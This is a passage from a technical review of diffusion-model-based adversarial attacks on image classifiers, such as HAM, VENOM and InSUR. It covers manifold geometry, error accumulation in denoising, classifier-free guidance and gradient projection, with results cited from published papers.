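A sideways push of size 4.48 is at right angles to the line from the centre, so by Pythagoras's theorem it only increases the latent's length from 128 to $\sqrt{128^2 + 4.48^2} \approx 128.08$. An outward push of the same size takes the latent more than six standard deviations off the shell.

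Twelve sideways pushes in the same direction add up to 53.76, which increases the latent's length from 128 to $\sqrt{128^2+53.76^2} = 138.8$. Each push is small and the first is exactly tangent to the shell, but the shell curves away while the pushes continue in a straight line. If the attacker recalculates the direction after every push, so that the next one is perpendicular to the current latent, the final length is only 128.9.

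Checking a latent's length is also not enough, because a latent can have the right length and still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a latent in which every number equals 1 has length exactly 128 but looks nothing like random noise.

### What a perfect denoiser would do

Chung and colleagues show that, under both of their assumptions, the best possible network's denoised estimate would be a projection, meaning the point on the manifold nearest to the noisy latent after allowing for the scaling. With this estimate, the DDIM step affects the two parts of a perturbation differently.

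Take first a perturbation $\delta$ perpendicular to the manifold. A perfect network would count all of it as noise, so its prediction would change by $\delta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The change in the next latent would then be

$$a_t\,\delta - \frac{b_t\,\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\delta$$

The perturbation shrinks at the same rate as the shell. A latent 3.5% too far out would stay 3.5% too far out at every later step, but because the shells shrink to nothing, none of the error would remain in the finished image.

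A perturbation along the manifold would leave the noise prediction unchanged. It would grow by the factor $a_t$ at each step, as the image content does, and remain as a change to the picture.

With a perfect denoiser, then, an attack could push the image along the manifold but not off it, provided that enough denoising followed the last push. The image drifts off the manifold only if the network makes mistakes away from the shell. Experiments are needed to determine how large those mistakes are and whether later steps correct them.

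### Errors in ordinary sampling

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary image generation, not adversarial attacks. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Sangineto and colleagues, 2023) points out that the network trains on noisy versions of real images, but during generation its input is its own output from the previous step. The paper calls this mismatch exposure bias, a term from text generation, where a model that learned to continue human sentences has to continue its own.

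To estimate the effect, they added noise to real 32 × 32 ImageNet pictures up to a chosen timestep and denoised them from there. The FID between the results and real pictures was 0.983 after 100 denoising steps and 3.544 after 1,000. Accumulated error would produce this increase, but the cause might be simpler, since a picture that goes through 1,000 steps starts as pure noise and the model has to generate all of it.

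Their remedy gives better evidence. They trained another network with a little extra noise in each input but the same target, so that it learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. FID hardly changed at 100 steps (0.972) but fell to 2.742 at 1,000. This training helped most when the network had to work from its own output for the most steps.

A second paper, *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* by Ning, Li and colleagues (2023), asks in which direction samples go wrong. It models the denoised estimate as the true image plus a random error with standard deviation $e_{t+1}$. One step of the standard sampler, which adds fresh noise, then gives a latent with variance

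$$(1-\bar\alpha_t) + k^2 e_{t+1}^2$$

where $k$ is the weight that the step gives to the denoised estimate. Training latents have variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. The extra term is a square, so any prediction error puts the sample outside the shell on average. In a 20-step test on CIFAR-10, the excess variance was largest near the end of sampling. The predicted noise was also greater in length at every timestep than for real images with noise added.

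Ning and colleagues then divided each noise prediction by a number slightly above 1. This lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 10.36 to 5.15 with 20 steps, and from 3.37 to 2.17 with 100 steps. The division corrects the length of the prediction but not its direction, so some error remains.

In *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added different amounts of noise to 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave them all to the network with the same timestep. The network predicted more noise when the input was too noisy for that timestep and less when it was too clean. It also predicted more noise for generated samples than for real noisy images, so the researchers concluded that generated samples are usually noisier than their timestep implies.

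They also criticise the earlier model of the error, which adds random error to the full image. This would give the denoised estimate more energy (mean squared size) than the images themselves, which is impossible because the estimate is an average over possible images. They therefore model the estimate as a weakened copy of the image plus an error, which means that samples have too little signal as well as too much noise.

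A perfect denoiser would also predict more noise for a latent that lies further out, so the larger predictions that Yu and colleagues describe as inaccurate may be correct. The remedy of dividing the prediction is also puzzling, because it removes less noise from a sample that supposedly has too much. The FID gains are good evidence that something is wrong with predictions on generated samples, but they don't establish exactly what.

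### Whether errors really accumulate

A chain of steps doesn't have to accumulate errors. Li and van der Schaar (2023), in *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, criticise earlier work for assuming that it does, since each step might reduce the error it receives. They write the relationship as

$$E_t^{\text{cumu}} = \mu_t\,E_{t+1}^{\text{cumu}} + E_t^{\text{mod}}$$

The cumulative error $E_t^{\text{cumu}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's latents after step $t$ and real images with the matching amount of noise. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The modular error $E_t^{\text{mod}}$ is the error of step $t$ alone. The amplification factor $\mu_t$ is the share of the earlier error that the step passes on, so no error would accumulate if $\mu_t$ were 0.

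Li and van der Schaar prove that $\mu_t \ge 1$ by assuming that the entropy of the latents (roughly, their randomness) never rises during denoising, and that the network's predictions follow a standard normal distribution whatever the input. The second assumption conflicts with the experiments above, in which predictions grew when inputs were too noisy.

Errors measured by KL divergence can add up, but a general property of the divergence also implies that no step can magnify the errors it receives. The sum $E_{t+1}^{\text{cumu}} + E_t^{\text{mod}}$ equals the divergence between the joint distributions of two consecutive latents, and ignoring one of the two latents can't increase a divergence, so $\mu_t \le 1$ without any special assumptions. If the theorem's assumptions hold, $\mu_t$ must be exactly 1.

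That limit applies to the distribution of all generated images, so the error in a single latent can still be large. The analysis also concerns samplers that add fresh noise, whereas ACA, DiffAttack and HAM denoise with deterministic DDIM. *SOAR* (2026) argues that in deterministic samplers an error at one step shifts every later state, and that the gap from the training data grows with the number of steps.

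Li and van der Schaar also measured the build-up of error, using a different distance between distributions because KL divergence was impractical to compute. On CIFAR-10 and 32 × 32 ImageNet, this distance rose rapidly towards the end of denoising. Some rise would be expected even without accumulation, because heavy noise hides differences between distributions and later latents are less noisy. But when they added the cumulative error to the training objective, the distance stayed nearly flat and FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.61 to 2.93. Together with the retraining results of Ning and colleagues, this is good evidence that ordinary sampling accumulates errors and that the accumulation harms the images.

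Some samplers correct part of the accumulated error. Ning and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding fresh noise during sampling can correct previous errors. They also found a smaller gap between training and sampling with Heun's method, which makes a second prediction to check each step. Plain DDIM adds no fresh noise and makes only one prediction per step.

### What an adversarial push adds

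Sampling errors are a by-product of imperfect training, but an attacker chooses each perturbation for its effect. Adversarial pushes tend to point in similar directions because they all increase the same classifier's loss on the same image. HAM also adds momentum, which makes each push resemble the previous ones. In the example above, 12 random pushes left the latent close to the shell, while 12 in a fixed direction moved it 15 standard deviations away. Real adversarial pushes will fall somewhere between these extremes.

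The attack also selects perturbations that survive denoising. HAM and DiffAttack compute gradients through the denoising steps, so a direction that those steps would erase has little effect on the loss and receives little weight. Wang and colleagues, building on the geometry of Chung and colleagues, argue that such a gradient lies almost entirely along the noisy manifold. But real networks denoise imperfectly, so the gradient can also point in directions where a small change to the latent makes the network produce a large error that fools the classifier, and a random error is unlikely to hit such a direction.

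Ning and colleagues added Gaussian noise during training to imitate sampling errors, but Li and van der Schaar object that such noise can't imitate the complex errors of real sampling. An optimised perturbation is even less like Gaussian noise, so a network that tolerates random errors might not tolerate errors chosen by an attacker.

The closest evidence on repeatedly pushing a sample from outside the model comes from image restoration. Chung and colleagues tested a method that forces the sample to match the known pixels after every denoising step. Smaller steps normally make a numerical method more accurate, but here the LPIPS distance got worse as the number of steps rose from a few hundred to 1,000. They concluded that small steps couldn't fix the method. The method pushes samples toward known pixels, while attacks push them toward a wrong label, so the comparison is only approximate.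 *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the same general explanation for guided generation, that outside guidance moves samples into regions where the model's errors compound.

### HAM's comparison of noise predictions

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in adversarial attacks themselves. They compared two denoising runs, one from the clean latent and one from the perturbed latent, by taking the inner product of the noise predictions at each timestep:

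$$\big\langle \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{clean}},t),\ \epsilon_\theta(\hat z_t,t)\big\rangle$$

The inner product of two arrays is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For arrays of fixed magnitude, it is largest when they point in the same direction. In single-latent attacks, the predictions moved further from the clean ones as denoising went on, and were furthest at the last step. HAM's predictions stayed much closer to the clean ones. These results support the middle of the proposed chain, since perturbing the latent changed the noise predictions and the change grew.

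This measure compares an attack with the path of one particular photograph, so it doesn't measure distance from the manifold. A perturbation that turned the picture into a different but equally natural one would also change the noise predictions, because the predicted noise is whatever remains after subtracting the estimated image. An attack that did nothing would get a perfect score. HAM changes photographs less than ACA does and corrects each latent by comparing it with the stored clean one, so it has an advantage on this measure whether or not its images are more natural.

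An inner product between noise predictions can also fail to show that a latent has left the manifold. In the 16,384-dimensional example, a perfect denoiser's noise prediction is the latent itself, and the clean prediction's inner product with itself is 16,384. After 12 sideways pushes in one direction, the inner product of the clean and pushed predictions is still 16,384, although the latent is far outside the shell. A single outward push raises it to 16,957, which looks like better agreement. The cosine of the angle between the predictions, which is the inner product divided by their lengths, would reveal the sideways pushes (0.92 instead of 1) but not the outward one.

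Part of the large deviation at the last step may come from the difficulty of predicting noise in a latent that has almost none left. Ning and colleagues cite earlier findings that noise predictions are very poor near $t = 0$, where the loss is several orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere.

### How much denoising removes

A real network, like a perfect one, removes part of a perturbation. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured this for purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then denoises it. They perturbed copies of one CIFAR-10 image, which lay at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. When every copy received the same random noise, purification reduced this distance by about three quarters, to 0.241. According to their analysis, the contraction comes from directions off the manifold, while perturbations along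 it mostly survive, as the projection argument predicts.

Denoising brought nearby images closer to one another but moved them away from the original photograph. With a deterministic DDIM sampler, purification raised the average distance from the clean image from 1.080 to 2.810. The added noise destroys some details, and the model fills in different ones. When each copy received different random noise, the cluster expanded to 3.282.

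These figures come from small pixel images with faint perturbations, so they don't carry over directly to attacks on Stable Diffusion's latents. The fixed-noise result is more relevant because a deterministic attack adds no fresh noise.

Whether drift grows depends on the balance between this contraction and the network's mistakes. As a simplified model, suppose that each denoising step multiplies the existing drift by a factor $c$, and that a stepwise attack then adds a push of size 1. After 12 pushes the total is

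$$1 + c + c^2 + \cdots + c^{11}$$

This comes to 4.7 with $c = 0.8$, 12 with $c = 1$, and 21.4 with $c = 1.1$. After 11 more steps, a single push of size 1 shrinks to 0.09 with $c = 0.8$, stays at 1 with $c = 1$, and grows to 2.9 with $c = 1.1$.

In this model, repeated pushes accumulate even when each denoising step removes a fifth of the drift. The "free-fall" after a single push increases the drift only if $c$ is above 1. Otherwise, the remaining steps leave the drift unchanged or reduce it. The factor $c$ probably isn't constant. It should be below 1 near the shell, where the network has had plenty of training data, and it may rise above 1 further out. A single large push could move the sample outside the region where denoising reduces drift, and a series of small pushes in similar directions could gradually do the same.

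## How text prompts destabilise the attack

Most diffusion-based attacks give the model a text prompt, which also steers every denoising step. Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial images' drift off the manifold partly to these prompts, so HAM doesn't use one.

A text prompt could destabilise the attack for three reasons. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect and may push the image outside the region of natural images. The caption may not match the image. Even a correct caption pulls the image towards its true class while the attack pulls it away. Dropping the prompt removes all three problems, but denoising without guidance also has drawbacks, and some attacks keep the text and try to stabilise the process instead.

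### Overshooting the prompted image

Classifier-free guidance places the denoised estimate on a line where the model's prediction without the prompt is at 0 and its prediction with the prompt is at 1. A guidance scale of $w$ puts the estimate at $w$, so Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 puts it 6.5 units beyond the prediction with the prompt. In *CFG++*, Chung and colleagues argue that this extrapolation takes the estimate off the data manifold. They assume that the manifold consists of flat pieces, so a point between two estimates on the same piece stays on it, but a point far beyond them may not.

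They find a second fault in the other half of the step. When DDIM adds noise back, CFG uses the guided noise prediction for this as well. The exaggeration therefore also displaces the latent from the noisy manifold of the next timestep. CFG++ changes this one line. It uses the guided estimate but adds back the noise predicted without the prompt:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0^{\,\lambda} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

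Here $\hat z_0^{\,\lambda}$ is the estimate with guidance weight $\lambda$, which replaces $w$ and normally lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.6 puts the estimate at 0.6 on the line, between the two predictions.

The contrast between 7.5 and 0.6 is less stark than it looks. The estimate and the predicted noise must combine to give the current latent, so moving the estimate forward moves the guided noise backward. When CFG adds that noise back, it undoes most of the jump. Write $q_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the ratio of noise to signal. Compared with an unprompted step, and measured on the same line, the next latent moves by

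$$w\left(1-\frac{q_{t-1}}{q_t}\right)\ \text{with CFG} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\ \text{with CFG++}$$

If a step lowers the ratio by 8%, CFG moves the latent by 7.5 × 0.08 = 0.6, and the two methods produce exactly the same result. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that CFG with a suitable time-varying scale has the same effect as CFG++. They also searched for the pairs of scales that gave the most similar images. In several of these pairs, including 7.5 with 0.6 and 12.5 with 1.0, the CFG++ scale is 8% of the CFG scale, as an 8% step implies.

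The methods differ most at the last step, where no noise is added back and nothing offsets the jump to 7.5. The harm may be small even there, because the prompted and unprompted estimates are nearly the same when little noise remains, so the jump is short.

Their measurements fit this more modest picture. They generated 10,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at each pair of scales:

| CFG scale | CFG++ weight | FID with CFG | FID with CFG++ |
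|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 13.84 | 12.75 |
| 5.0 | 0.4 | 15.08 | 14.95 |
| 7.5 | 0.6 | 17.71 | 17.47 |
| 9.0 | 0.8 | 20.01 | 19.34 |
| 12.5 | 1.0 | 21.23 | 20.88 |

The amount of guidance affects the score far more here than the choice of noise to add back. CFG++ scores better in every row, but at the default scale it gains only 0.24. Lowering the ordinary CFG scale from 7.5 to 2.0 gains 3.87, though the images then match their prompts somewhat less closely.

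Strong guidance also harms newer models. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, raised the guidance scale from 7 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and FID rose from 35.6 to 52.7 as colours became more saturated. A version of CFG++ adapted to this type of model reduced FID at scale 15 to 44.5 but needed roughly twice as many network evaluations. The paper also measures how much guidance locally compresses or spreads out the probability of images. This effect was small compared with the model's own for most of the run but rose sharply near the end, so the paper's method weakens guidance there.

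### Why guidance spoils inversion

Guidance also makes DDIM inversion less accurate, because it magnifies the error in the noise prediction borrowed from a neighbouring latent. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions at a latent $z$. Even if the two unprompted predictions agree perfectly, the borrowed prediction is wrong by about

$$w\,\big[\Delta(z_t)-\Delta(z_{t-1})\big]$$

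Any change in the prompt's influence between neighbouring latents is therefore multiplied by 7.5. CFG++ multiplies it by $\lambda$ instead, which is 0.6 in the matching case.

Chung and colleagues take this as proof that CFG++ inverts more accurately. The comparison overstates the difference for most steps, because the cancellation described above also shrinks the effect of CFG's error on the latent. It holds in full for the first step, which starts from a clean image with no noise to offset anything, and any error there carries through all the later steps. In tests on 5,000 COCO photographs, CFG++ gave better reconstructions at every scale.

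ACA inverts the image without guidance, so it needs null-text inversion to correct the mismatch with guided denoising. HAM avoids this mismatch by using no prompt during inversion or denoising.

### Captions and the true class

A prompt can also mean something other than what the attacker intended. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generated pictures from the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, some of which are ambiguous, such as "drake" and "black widow". Without any attack, a standard ResNet-50 classifier gave the intended label to only 40% of the pictures. *VENOM* then discarded every category whose picture the classifier got wrong, which left 466, and accuracy on these was 72%. If every category had the same number of pictures, accuracy on the discarded ones must have averaged about 12%.

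That gap is large, but not all of it comes from ambiguity. A badly drawn picture or a mistake by the classifier would also have led to a category's removal, and discarding failures raises the average whatever their cause. The effect of ambiguity should also be weaker in attacks on photographs, because a partly noised photograph of a duck still contains information about the duck, which a misleading caption would have to counteract.

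Wang and colleagues say that ambiguous or misaligned prompts destabilise the denoising path and cause artefacts. They cite work by Sarıyıldız and colleagues to support this, but that work studies learning from synthetic copies of ImageNet, not adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues do not vary the caption in their own experiments.

The conflict over the true class is different, because a perfectly chosen caption makes it stronger. By Bayes's rule, the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions acts as the gradient of a classifier hidden inside the diffusion model, one that estimates the probability of the caption $C$ given the latent. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, subtracts the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for the true class $y$. Leaving out the decoder, the two pushes add up to

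$$w\,\nabla \log p_\theta(C\mid z_t)\;-\;s\,\nabla \log p_f(y\mid z_t)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the diffusion model's implicit classifier, $p_f$ is the surrogate and $s$ is the strength of the attack. If the two classifiers were identical and $w$ equalled $s$, the pushes would cancel and the attack would do nothing. It makes progress only where the classifiers disagree.

An attacker wants an image that still looks like a dog but that the surrogate no longer labels as one, and the disagreement between the two classifiers leads in that direction. But raising $s$ to overpower the prompt is dangerous, because two large opposing pushes rarely cancel exactly, and what remains may have little to do with natural images.

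Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' results on photographs give some indirect evidence of this conflict. The targeted version of their attack, VENOM, by default pushes the image toward the classifier's second most likely label, while the untargeted version only pushes it away from the true label. The targeted version had a much better FID (36.4, against 62.2 for the untargeted version), but its images fooled ViT only 17.2% of the time, against 40.6%. They attribute the untargeted version's lower image quality to the push away from the true label. But the two versions may also differ in how much they change each image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conflict with the prompt.

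### HAM's second self-attention pass

HAM removes the text by rerouting information inside the noise-prediction network, without retraining it. An attention block normally has a self-attention layer followed by a cross-attention layer. In self-attention, each position in the image draws information from other positions, so a patch of fur can take its texture from the fur around it. The text enters through the cross-attention layer, which HAM replaces with another pass through self-attention.

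1. The block receives a feature map $\phi$, which holds a list of numbers for each position. Three trained matrices turn it into queries, keys and values. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the first one takes.
2. The block adds the outcome to the original features, giving $\phi_{\text{self}}$. Up to this point nothing has changed from the normal network.
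3. Instead of fetching keys and values from the text, HAM applies the same three matrices again, this time to $\phi_{\text{self}}$. This gives new queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, all from the image.
4. It computes a new attention map and adds the result to the features:

$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \phi_{\text{self}^2} = MV + \phi_{\text{self}}$$

where $d$ is the length of each query. The softmax turns each position's matches into weights that add up to 1. The rest of the network then continues as usual and produces a single noise prediction, with no guidance scale and nothing to extrapolate.

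Wang and colleagues describe the two passes as a repair mechanism. The first sets the overall structure, and the second uses that structure to correct local inconsistencies left by the perturbation. They apply it only late in denoising, when self-attention matters most according to earlier work they cite.

However, the network was never trained in this arrangement. Even an ordinary unprompted prediction passes through cross-attention, which receives the embedding of an empty prompt. The rerouted prediction is therefore not the one trained on noisy natural images, and diffusion theory gives no reason to expect it to point back to the manifold. HAM's inversion formula, by contrast, uses the ordinary empty-prompt prediction. If inversion and regeneration really use different networks, the photograph would change slightly even with no attack.

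The case for replacing CFG with double self-attention therefore rests on experiment. Wang and colleagues started their ablation from an attack that used CFG and perturbed the latent at many steps. The replacement lowered FID from 69.7 to 62.9, closing more than half of the gap to unaltered photographs, which score 57.8. On its own, the replacement did not improve transfer to other classifiers.

The ablation removes the text and adds a self-attention pass at the same time. One control would run the same attack with an empty prompt and ordinary cross-attention. Another would keep the prompt but set $w = 1$, which removes only the extrapolation. The main paper includes neither run, so the improvement could come from removing a bad caption, removing the extrapolation or adding the extra pass. If the baseline regenerated the photographs without null-text inversion, part of its poor score may also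 be reconstruction error.

DiffAttack also reached an FID of 62.9 in those tests, with the same ResNet-50 surrogate. It uses a text prompt, although it tunes the empty-prompt embeddings and perturbs a single latent. An attack can therefore use text and still match the image quality that HAM's swap achieved by removing text.

### What samples lose without guidance

Outside adversarial work, guidance usually makes images look better. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) trace this to the regions between clusters of similar images in *Saddle-Free Guidance*. Images in the clusters have high probability, and the lower-probability region between two clusters is called a saddle. A sample can get stuck there and become an unlikely mixture of two kinds of image.

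To test how well networks learn these regions, they built an artificial dataset of 16 clusters in 256 dimensions, all equally far apart. They trained networks of three sizes and measured their errors at the clusters, far outside them, and halfway between pairs. Errors were largest halfway between pairs at most noise levels. The largest network's error was 10 times lower than the smallest's at the clusters and 3 times lower far outside them, but only 1.3 times lower halfway between pairs. Using a larger network therefore does little to reduce the errors between clusters.

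In tests on a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a branching fractal, unguided samples ended up in these gaps. CFG removed many of these stray samples, but it also made the samples less varied. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced vague images with little clear structure. With CFG, the images were sharp and matched the prompt, but their subjects had similar poses and an airbrushed look.

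Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They generated one-dimensional data from two narrow clusters at −1 and 1, and followed each sample as it was denoised. Guidance bent the paths away from the boundary between the classes, and larger guidance scales bent them further. They argue that low-quality samples usually arise near such boundaries, where it is hard to learn what distinguishes the classes.

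An attack deliberately pushes the image towards the surrogate classifier's decision boundary. If this were the true boundary between dogs and cats, the attack would lead into the region where the diffusion model predicts noise least accurately, and a prompt saying "dog" would help keep the image out. But the surrogate's boundary can lie elsewhere, so an adversarial image may cross it while remaining an ordinary dog image, both to a person and under the diffusion model. Zhao and Schwing also found that a misleading classifier can make guided samples arbitrarily bad, though the classifiers they studied were simply inaccurate, while an attacker uses the classifier's gradient to mislead on purpose.

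Neither paper shows that attacks need a prompt. Most of the evidence comes from small artificial datasets, and Zhao and Schwing found the opposite effect on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. FID was 1.85 at a scale of 1.0, which uses the class label without extrapolation, and rose to 5.10 at 1.75 and 16.34 at 4.0. They suggest that the classes of CIFAR-10 overlap so little that pushing samples away from the boundaries does not help much.

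Guidance can also work without text. Yeats and colleagues' method estimates the direction in which the log-probability curves upwards most strongly and pushes the sample along it. At a saddle, this direction leads towards the peaks. The method needs no labels or extra training and takes about as much computation as CFG. In unprompted generation of ImageNet pictures, it reduced FID by about 40% from the unguided score of 14.94.

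The starting point also matters. These experiments generate samples from pure noise, and the sampler has to choose a cluster along the way. HAM starts from a partly inverted photograph, which already settles much of that choice. HAM can therefore plausibly do without a prompt, while an attack that generates its images from noise probably can't. The more basic reason such an attack needs a prompt is to specify what the image should show.

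### Keeping the prompt and steadying the attack

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues designed VENOM to create adversarial images from a text description, with or without a photograph to start from. It leaves the prompt alone and controls the attack. After each denoising step, VENOM decodes the latent and computes the gradient $g_t$ that makes the classifier favour the wrong label. It then averages this gradient with earlier ones and adds the average to the latent:

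$$v_t = \beta\,v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t, \qquad z_{t-1} \leftarrow z_{t-1} + s\,v_t$$

With $\beta$ set to 0.5, each new gradient makes up half of the push. This averaging, a form of momentum, keeps the direction from changing sharply between steps.

VENOM also switches the attack off once the classifier mislabels the decoded image, which lets the prompt and the denoiser repair the image. If the repairs restore the correct label, VENOM switches the attack back on. After two complete runs have failed, it leaves the attack on throughout.

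They tested this on 2,330 images generated from noise and measured FID against versions made from the same noise without an attack. With neither momentum nor the switch, FID was 36.1. The switch alone lowered it to 15.1, and adding momentum lowered it to 14.5. The full method fooled ResNet-50, the classifier it was attacking, 99.2% of the time. All four versions used the prompt, so the large improvement came from attacking less often. At least in this setting, unnecessary adversarial pushes damaged the images far more than any instability that remained with the prompt.

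VENOM's images transferred poorly, fooling ViT 35% of the time and two other classifiers about 50% of the time. Some rival attacks scored higher, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues say that two of them, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, produced invalid images in nearly half of cases, which raises their success rates because classifiers mislabel ruined images. SD-NAE perturbs the prompt's embedding instead of the latent, which often produced images that no longer matched their labels. All these rates are hard to interpret because ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of the unattacked images from the categories the researchers had kept.

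On photographs, the untargeted version of VENOM had a worse FID than DiffAttack (62.2 against 55.8) and fooled ViT less often (40.6% against 50.4%), but it did better against every defence tested.

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) addresses the problem of vague prompts. A prompt such as "a dog sitting on the floor" fits many images, and the text can steer the latent towards different ones as denoising proceeds, so an adversarial direction computed early may be useless a few steps later. The paper's method, InSUR, tries to predict sooner which image the text will steer the latent towards.

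Before each push, InSUR takes at most four large DDIM steps from the current latent to a rough version of the final image, using the prompt. It computes the classifier's gradient on this preview and backpropagates it through the preview steps to the latent. HAM's simulated runs serve the same purpose but follow every remaining step. Hu and colleagues avoid differentiating through the whole denoising process, partly because it takes a lot of computing resources and partly because the optimisation might fool the diffusion model instead of the classifier, producing an image that doesn't match the prompt.

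InSUR also denoises an unattacked version of each image and limits the distance between the two versions. Its success rate accounts for whether the classifier labels the unattacked version correctly, which addresses the baseline problem in VENOM's figures. Hu and colleagues average this rate over six classifiers, usually including the surrogate, so it doesn't measure only transfer.

With ViT-B as the surrogate, a one-step preview raised the success rate from 43.3% to 54.7%, and a preview of up to four steps raised it to 60.1%. The images also stayed slightly closer to their twins, with LPIPS falling from 0.055 to 0.047, but the time per image rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds. The same text prompt was present throughout, so the more accurate gradient improved both the attack and the images.

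A further change does weaken the text, but only in part of the picture. InSUR blends the two noise predictions with a mask $M$, which varies from place to place:

$$\epsilon = (1-M)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + M\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)$$

The mask is strong in the middle, where the object usually is, and weak at the edges, so the attack can change the background more freely. When Hu and colleagues allowed only small departures from the twin, the mask raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3%, with almost no change in LPIPS. When they allowed larger departures, the success rate was 75.9% with or without the mask, though the mask still improved an automatic image-quality score.

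With the same pretrained diffusion model and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, InSUR's attacks on ImageNet categories succeeded 62.0% of the time and VENOM's 34.4%. VENOM's images were closer to their twins, with an LPIPS of 0.023 against 0.031. In a harder test, the wrong label had to fall outside a broader category, so mistaking one kind of shark for another didn't count. InSUR did better on both measures in that test, with a success rate of 47.9% against 34.9% and an LPIPS of 0.033 against 0.043.

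## Restricting the direction of each perturbation

The direction of a push matters more than its size. In the 16,384-dimensional example, a sideways push has to be 19 times as long as an outward one to move the latent one standard deviation off its shell. Halving an outward push halves the distance the latent moves off the shell, but turning the push sideways removes nearly all of that distance without shortening the push. Existing methods differ in how they find the sideways directions and in how much of the outward part they remove.

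### Taking the gradient through the denoised estimate

Chung and colleagues found one way to do this in their work on image restoration. The task is to recover an image $x$ from a measurement $y = Hx$, where $H$ might, for example, keep only the undamaged pixels. An obvious method compares the noisy sample with a noisy version of $y$ after each denoising step and moves the sample to reduce the difference. Chung and colleagues compare $y$ with the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ instead, but still differentiate with respect to the noisy sample $x_t$. An attack can do the same with a classifier's loss $L$, and the chain rule gives

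$$\nabla_{x_t} L\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big) = J^\top\, \nabla_{\hat x_0} L, \qquad J = \frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t}$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the estimate changes with small changes in the noisy sample. If the manifold is flat and the network is perfect, the estimate is the nearest clean point, so $J$ is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent directions, up to a scale factor. This projection is symmetric, so $J^\top$ also projects the gradient onto the tangent directions, up to the same factor.

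Suppose the clean data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane and the classifier's gradient at the estimate is $(0.5, 5)$. Adding this gradient directly to the noisy sample would move the sample almost perpendicular to the axis. Multiplying the gradient by $J^\top$ first removes its vertical component, leaving $(0.5, 0)$ up to scale. Chung and colleagues call the result the manifold-constrained gradient.

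ACA's skip gradient and the recognition version of ScoreAdv both lose this filter because they simplify $J$ to a multiple of the identity matrix, which does not remove the off-manifold part of the gradient.

Chung and colleagues tested the filter by filling in a missing square in photographs of faces. When they computed the gradient on the noisy sample, the LPIPS distance from the original photographs was 0.271. Taking the gradient through the denoised estimate reduced it to 0.124. When they also forced the known pixels to match after every step, the distances fell to 0.128 and 0.089. However, the method compares clean images instead of noisy ones and also multiplies the gradient by $J^\top$, and either change could explain the gain. A run that measured the loss on the estimate but left out $J^\top$ would separate their effects. Backpropagation also slows the method, which took 82 seconds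 to restore an image, compared with 39 for one that only forces the pixels to match.

### HAM's update rule

HAM uses the same principle, but with a full simulated denoising run in place of the one-step estimate. Wang and colleagues then process the gradient in three stages. The first adds momentum:

$$g_t = 0.9\,g_{t+1} + \nabla_{z_t} L_{\text{ce}}$$

At the twelfth and last push, the first gradient still has $0.9^{11} \approx 31\%$ of its original weight.

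The second stage removes the component of $g_t$ that lies along the predicted noise $\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$:

$$\Pi(g_t) = g_t - \frac{g_t\cdot \epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|^2}\,\epsilon$$

Wang and colleagues treat the predicted noise as the normal direction of the noisy manifold. Rearranging the formula for the denoised estimate shows why:

$$z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat z_0 = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

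The left-hand side is the line from the scaled clean estimate to the noisy latent. If that estimate is the nearest clean point, the line crosses the shell at a right angle.

The third stage keeps only the sign of each entry and scales the result to the noise level:

$$\hat z_t = z_t + s_t\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\Pi(g_t)\big), \qquad s_t = 0.035\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}$$

Here $T$ is the timestep at which the attack starts. The shell's radius is also proportional to $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so every push covers the same fraction of the radius. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule and evenly spaced steps, $s_t$ would fall from 0.035 to about 0.008 over the 12 pushes, but would stay at about 4.6% of the noise's standard deviation. A fixed step of 0.035 would reach about 20% of the standard deviation by the last push.

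*Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) uses the same scaling in a method for testing whether a recording was in a model's training data. There, the scaling keeps the size of perturbations in proportion to the noise, to make them comparable across timesteps.

### What the sign does to the projection

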